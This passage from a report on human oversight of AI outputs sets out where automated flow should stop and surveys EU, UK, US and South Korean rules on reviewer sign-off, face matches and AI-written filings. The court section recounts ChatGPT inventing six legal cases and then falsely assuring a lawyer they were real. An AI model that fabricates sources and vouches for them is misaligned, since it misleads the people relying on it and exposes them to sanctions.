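The table applies this reasoning to five common outputs. An organization can use these stopping points as a basis for its own rules, which should also reflect its measured error rates.

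| Output | Where automated flow should stop | Evidence the person needs | Can the action be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Before a change reaches a live system that people depend on, or an agent deletes data or changes permissions | The original requirement, tests that the model did not write, and the current state of the live system | Usually, by restoring the old code, but deleted data and lost orders may be gone |
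| Summaries and reports | Before anyone uses one for treatment, a legal decision or an official record | The original recording or documents, including facts that the summary may have left out | Staff can correct the text, but not always the copies or the decisions based on it |
| Closed alerts | Before closing an alert that has a high risk score, concerns a critical system or rests on searches that found nothing | Activity records from the right machine and time, and evidence of a harmless explanation | An analyst can reopen the alert while the records exist, but can't reverse what an attacker did meanwhile |
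| Identity matches | Before police show the person's picture to a witness, seek a warrant or make an arrest | Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as location, payment records or fingerprints | Police can correct the record, but can't give back time in jail |
| Automatic containment | Before disconnecting a system that affects safety or many users; elsewhere, a person should review the action soon afterwards | The activity that triggered it, and who depends on the machine or account | Usually, by reconnecting it, but interrupted care or lost work may be permanent |

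## What do laws and official rules require?

Most laws on AI-assisted decisions require that a person be able to reject an output. Few require the person to check it against evidence from outside the system, and none of the main ones explicitly requires an organization to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The table shows, for six rules, whether someone could comply by approving an output without checking it.

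| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Is approval without checking enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, for example in hiring, credit or policing | Applies from December 2027 | Possibly, but not for certain biometric matches |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A solely automated decision that seriously affects a person | In force | No, the decision still counts as automated |
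| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A solely automated decision that seriously affects a person | In force since February 2026 | No, but an organization may usually automate the decision if it provides safeguards |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An AI output that is a main basis for a serious federal decision | Issued in April 2025 | No, the agency must also test and monitor the system |
| California's law on AI-written police reports | An officer uses AI to write a report | In force since January 2026 | No, the officer must confirm that the facts are true |
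| Rule 11 of the US federal courts | A lawyer signs a court filing | In force | No, the signature certifies a reasonable inquiry |

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027, as the start date for these uses and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

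The Act covers a high-risk system that is already in use on the starting date only if the system later changes in certain ways, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. In the original Act, these were significant changes to the system's design. Certain systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

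The central provision, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice.

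Organizations that use the systems have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs might record how often an overseer rejected an output, but they would not show how many wrong outputs the overseer accepted.

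Suppose a trained employee at a bank has the authority to reject an AI system's credit assessments but approves every one without reading it. The bank has appointed a suitable person, and the system lets that person intervene. A regulator could still argue that the oversight is ineffective, since Article 14 requires it to aim to prevent or minimize risks. But neither article plainly requires the employee to check each assessment, so the bank would have a defense.

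Technical standards may eventually settle such questions, because under the Act, a system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. As of October 2026, only one such standard, on developers' quality management, was available and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated).

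The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Approving a match without checking it would clearly break this rule.

But EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, border control, migration and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. These are the settings where a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

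The check may also be weaker than it sounds. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The Act doesn't specify what evidence they must use, so two officers could separately compare the same two photographs and both mistake a lookalike for the right person.

Article 26, as originally enacted, adds rules for police who search recorded footage. They may not make a decision that harms a person's legal position "based solely" on the system's output, and they must document each use in the police file. The documentation rule would make it harder to hide a face search behind a phrase such as "has been identified", as happened in the charging document in Christopher Gatlin's case.

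Police must also get authorization within 48 hours when they use such a system to search for a particular suspect, but not when they use it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The search that led police in Florida to Robert Dillon was an initial identification, so a similar search in the EU might not need authorization. Police must report each year on their use of these systems, but Article 26 doesn't specifically require them to count wrong matches.

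### A credit score that in effect decides

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

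When an organization relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the people affected must at least be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The human intervention can happen after the decision, and only if someone asks for it. Article 22 therefore allows some serious decisions to be automated.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by providing only a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the EU largely ruled this out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

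The court reasoned that a "decision" can include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated this score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role", calculating it was itself an automated decision.

Otherwise, the court said, there would be a gap in people's legal protection. The bank usually couldn't explain the score because it didn't have the details, and the agency could refuse to because it hadn't made the decision. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

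The ruling does not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. A score that led to refusal in nearly every case clearly qualified, but one that a lender followed in 60 percent of cases would be harder to classify.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the system is also an unclear sign of whether they are checking its outputs. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors without rejecting anything correct, that reviewer still approves 98.6 percent of outputs, compared with 100 percent for someone who never looks. An organization would have to test reviewers to tell the two apart, for instance by planting known errors.

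An organization also cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes European guidelines that rule out "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose. If someone routinely applies the system's results without any actual influence on them, the decisions are still solely automated.

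The AEPD recommends checking whether reviewers have the authority, training, information, independence and time to change a decision. In its example, a person must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. In an eight-hour day, that means reading about 21 pages a minute. Employers can also discourage disagreement by limiting how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or by making reviewers worse off for disputing them.

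The AEPD's list is the closest that official advice comes to the research on why reviewers miss errors. But it assesses reviewers' working conditions, not their results, so it would not reveal if a reviewer with all five advantages missed half of the errors.

Companies that break the rules on automated decisions can face large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

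The article may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider revision of digital laws, but an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position was a starting point for negotiations, not a new law.

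### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

On February 5, 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organization that automates a significant decision must tell people about it and let them comment, contest it, and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

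Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the phrase in draft guidance from March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
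- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision

The person must do this before each decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The organization should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

If the ICO's reading is right, when an organization reviews only selected cases, its decisions in the rest are solely automated, however well it chose which cases to review. In the UK, it could often still make those decisions lawfully if it provided the safeguards, but in the EU it would need one of Article 22's exceptions.

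The ICO's tests would rule out a bare sign-off, but they don't require human validation. Under them, the reviewer should consider the data behind the decision, which may all come from the same system. In one example that the ICO counts as meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. But if the clock is wrong, the manager could read every entry carefully and still warn the wrong employee. Door records or a conversation with the employee might expose the mistake, but the example includes neither.

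The law may also exclude some simple software. The ICO says that a decision must involve evaluating personal information, and that automatically applying a rule a person has already set doesn't count. It gives the harmless example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly found thousands of people guilty of benefit fraud, also relied mostly on fixed rules. MiDAS would probably still be covered because it compared people's records and drew a conclusion about them, but it could be hard to tell which systems are covered.

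A separate law applies the same test to UK police. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, covers decisions with an adverse legal effect, among others. The officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary in a town he had never visited said they had compared the pictures themselves. If courts apply tests like the ICO's, that comparison might well count as meaningful human involvement, even though it relied on the same resemblance as the software.

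The ICO looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. In a draft assessment in May, the ICO (2026) also noted "inconsistent implementation" of meaningful human involvement.

The guidance is not final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still lists it as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions and was collecting evidence about AI agents until November 20.

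### US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for the federal government's own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

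An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the staff who operate it, arrange suitable human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

Like the SCHUFA ruling, this definition depends on how much the output influences the decision. A high-impact system stays in that category even if an official approves the result. Testing and monitoring would also provide evidence of how often the system is wrong, and many rules on human review don't require such evidence. But an agency could measure the error rate accurately and still not know how many of those errors its staff catch.

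The memorandum doesn't bind private companies or local police, so it would not have covered Amazon's outages or Dillon's arrest.

### Police reports and face matches in US states

Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they used AI to write an official report. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. If an officer signs without reading the report, it may look compliant, but the signature would be a false statement.

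The California law also requires departments to keep the first AI-written draft. A defense lawyer who obtains it can compare it with the final report and the body-camera recording. If the draft and the final report both say a suspect reached for a weapon, but the recording shows no such thing, the officer evidently missed the error. A department could use a sample of these drafts to estimate how many errors its officers catch, although the law doesn't require this. Utah adopted a shorter rule in 2025 that also requires disclosure and a statement that the officer checked the report.

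Rules on face matching vary much more. Many depend on the word "solely", which also appears in the AI Act. Under the Orlando police policy, officers may not act "solely" on a face search. Right on Crime, a conservative justice-reform group, reproduces the policy.

A photo lineup easily satisfies that wording, because once a witness has picked the person, the match is no longer the only basis for an arrest. But the witness's choice may not be independent of the match.

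Two bills in Florida's 2026 session, HB 875 and SB 1202, would have barred police who used face recognition to identify a suspect from holding a lineup without a basis for suspicion "independent of the use of facial recognition technology". In Dillon's case, police would have needed something like a payment record before showing the restaurant manager his picture. According to Right on Crime, neither bill received a hearing.

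Some places require police to back up a face match with other evidence. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 allows a face match to help establish probable cause only with additional, independently obtained evidence. A 2024 settlement over Robert Williams's wrongful arrest bars Detroit police from arresting someone on a face match alone, or on a lineup that directly follows one. These rules come closest to human validation because they specify what kind of evidence police need, not just that a person must be involved. An officer who approved a match without gathering that evidence would not comply, however senior or well trained.

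### Industrial control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, power grids and factory machines. The guidance strongly advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. It also recommends keeping people responsible for important actions and making sure equipment can fail safely.

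Approving a model's output without checking it would be a poor way to follow this advice. If an operator approves a model's suggestion to open a valve without first reading the pressure gauge, the operator has effectively let the model make the safety decision. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator would not break the law merely by ignoring it, but other safety regulations for a power station or water plant may still apply.

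### Courts and invented citations

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The rule predates language models, and it applies whether or not the lawyer used AI.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. According to *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (Jeong, 2026), the lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that they were and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, but he did not look. In 2023, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them.

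Asking the same model again did not count as checking, because the second answer was no more independent than the first. A search of either database would have exposed the problem in minutes.

Some later penalties were heavier. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't deterring lawyers and removed three of them from a case over invented citations. Two months later, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability*, from November 2026, says that every month another attorney finds such an error in a filing.

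Courts are better placed to catch errors than most organizations that review AI outputs. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every citation, and the judge can do so too. Neither helped produce the brief, and both can check it against a reliable record. Few people try as hard to find a mistake in a patient's summary or a closed security alert. Even so, nobody knows how many invented citations get through, because the known cases are only the ones that somebody caught.

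On March 31, 2026, South Korea's court administration proposed several responses to false AI-generated material in court submissions. Judges could order the responsible party to pay legal costs, restrict its use of the submission, mention the false material in the judgment, or refer the lawyer to the bar association for discipline. Like the American rules, these proposals would penalize people who fail to verify AI output rather than ban the use of AI.

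Companies, as well as lawyers, have faced consequences. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm admitted problems in a government report that cited papers and a court judgment that did not exist. It issued a corrected version without 14 of the original 141 references and refunded part of its fee. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong advice to a customer. A company can therefore be liable for an AI output even if no employee saw it.

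Jeong argues that a sign-off can make a company's legal position worse. If employees only press an "approve" button, the record shows that the company could have checked the output and didn't, which makes a breach of its duty of care easier to see. He recommends recording who compared the output with which source, and what they corrected or rejected. This is a legal opinion, not a court ruling, but it gives companies a practical reason to record more than approvals.
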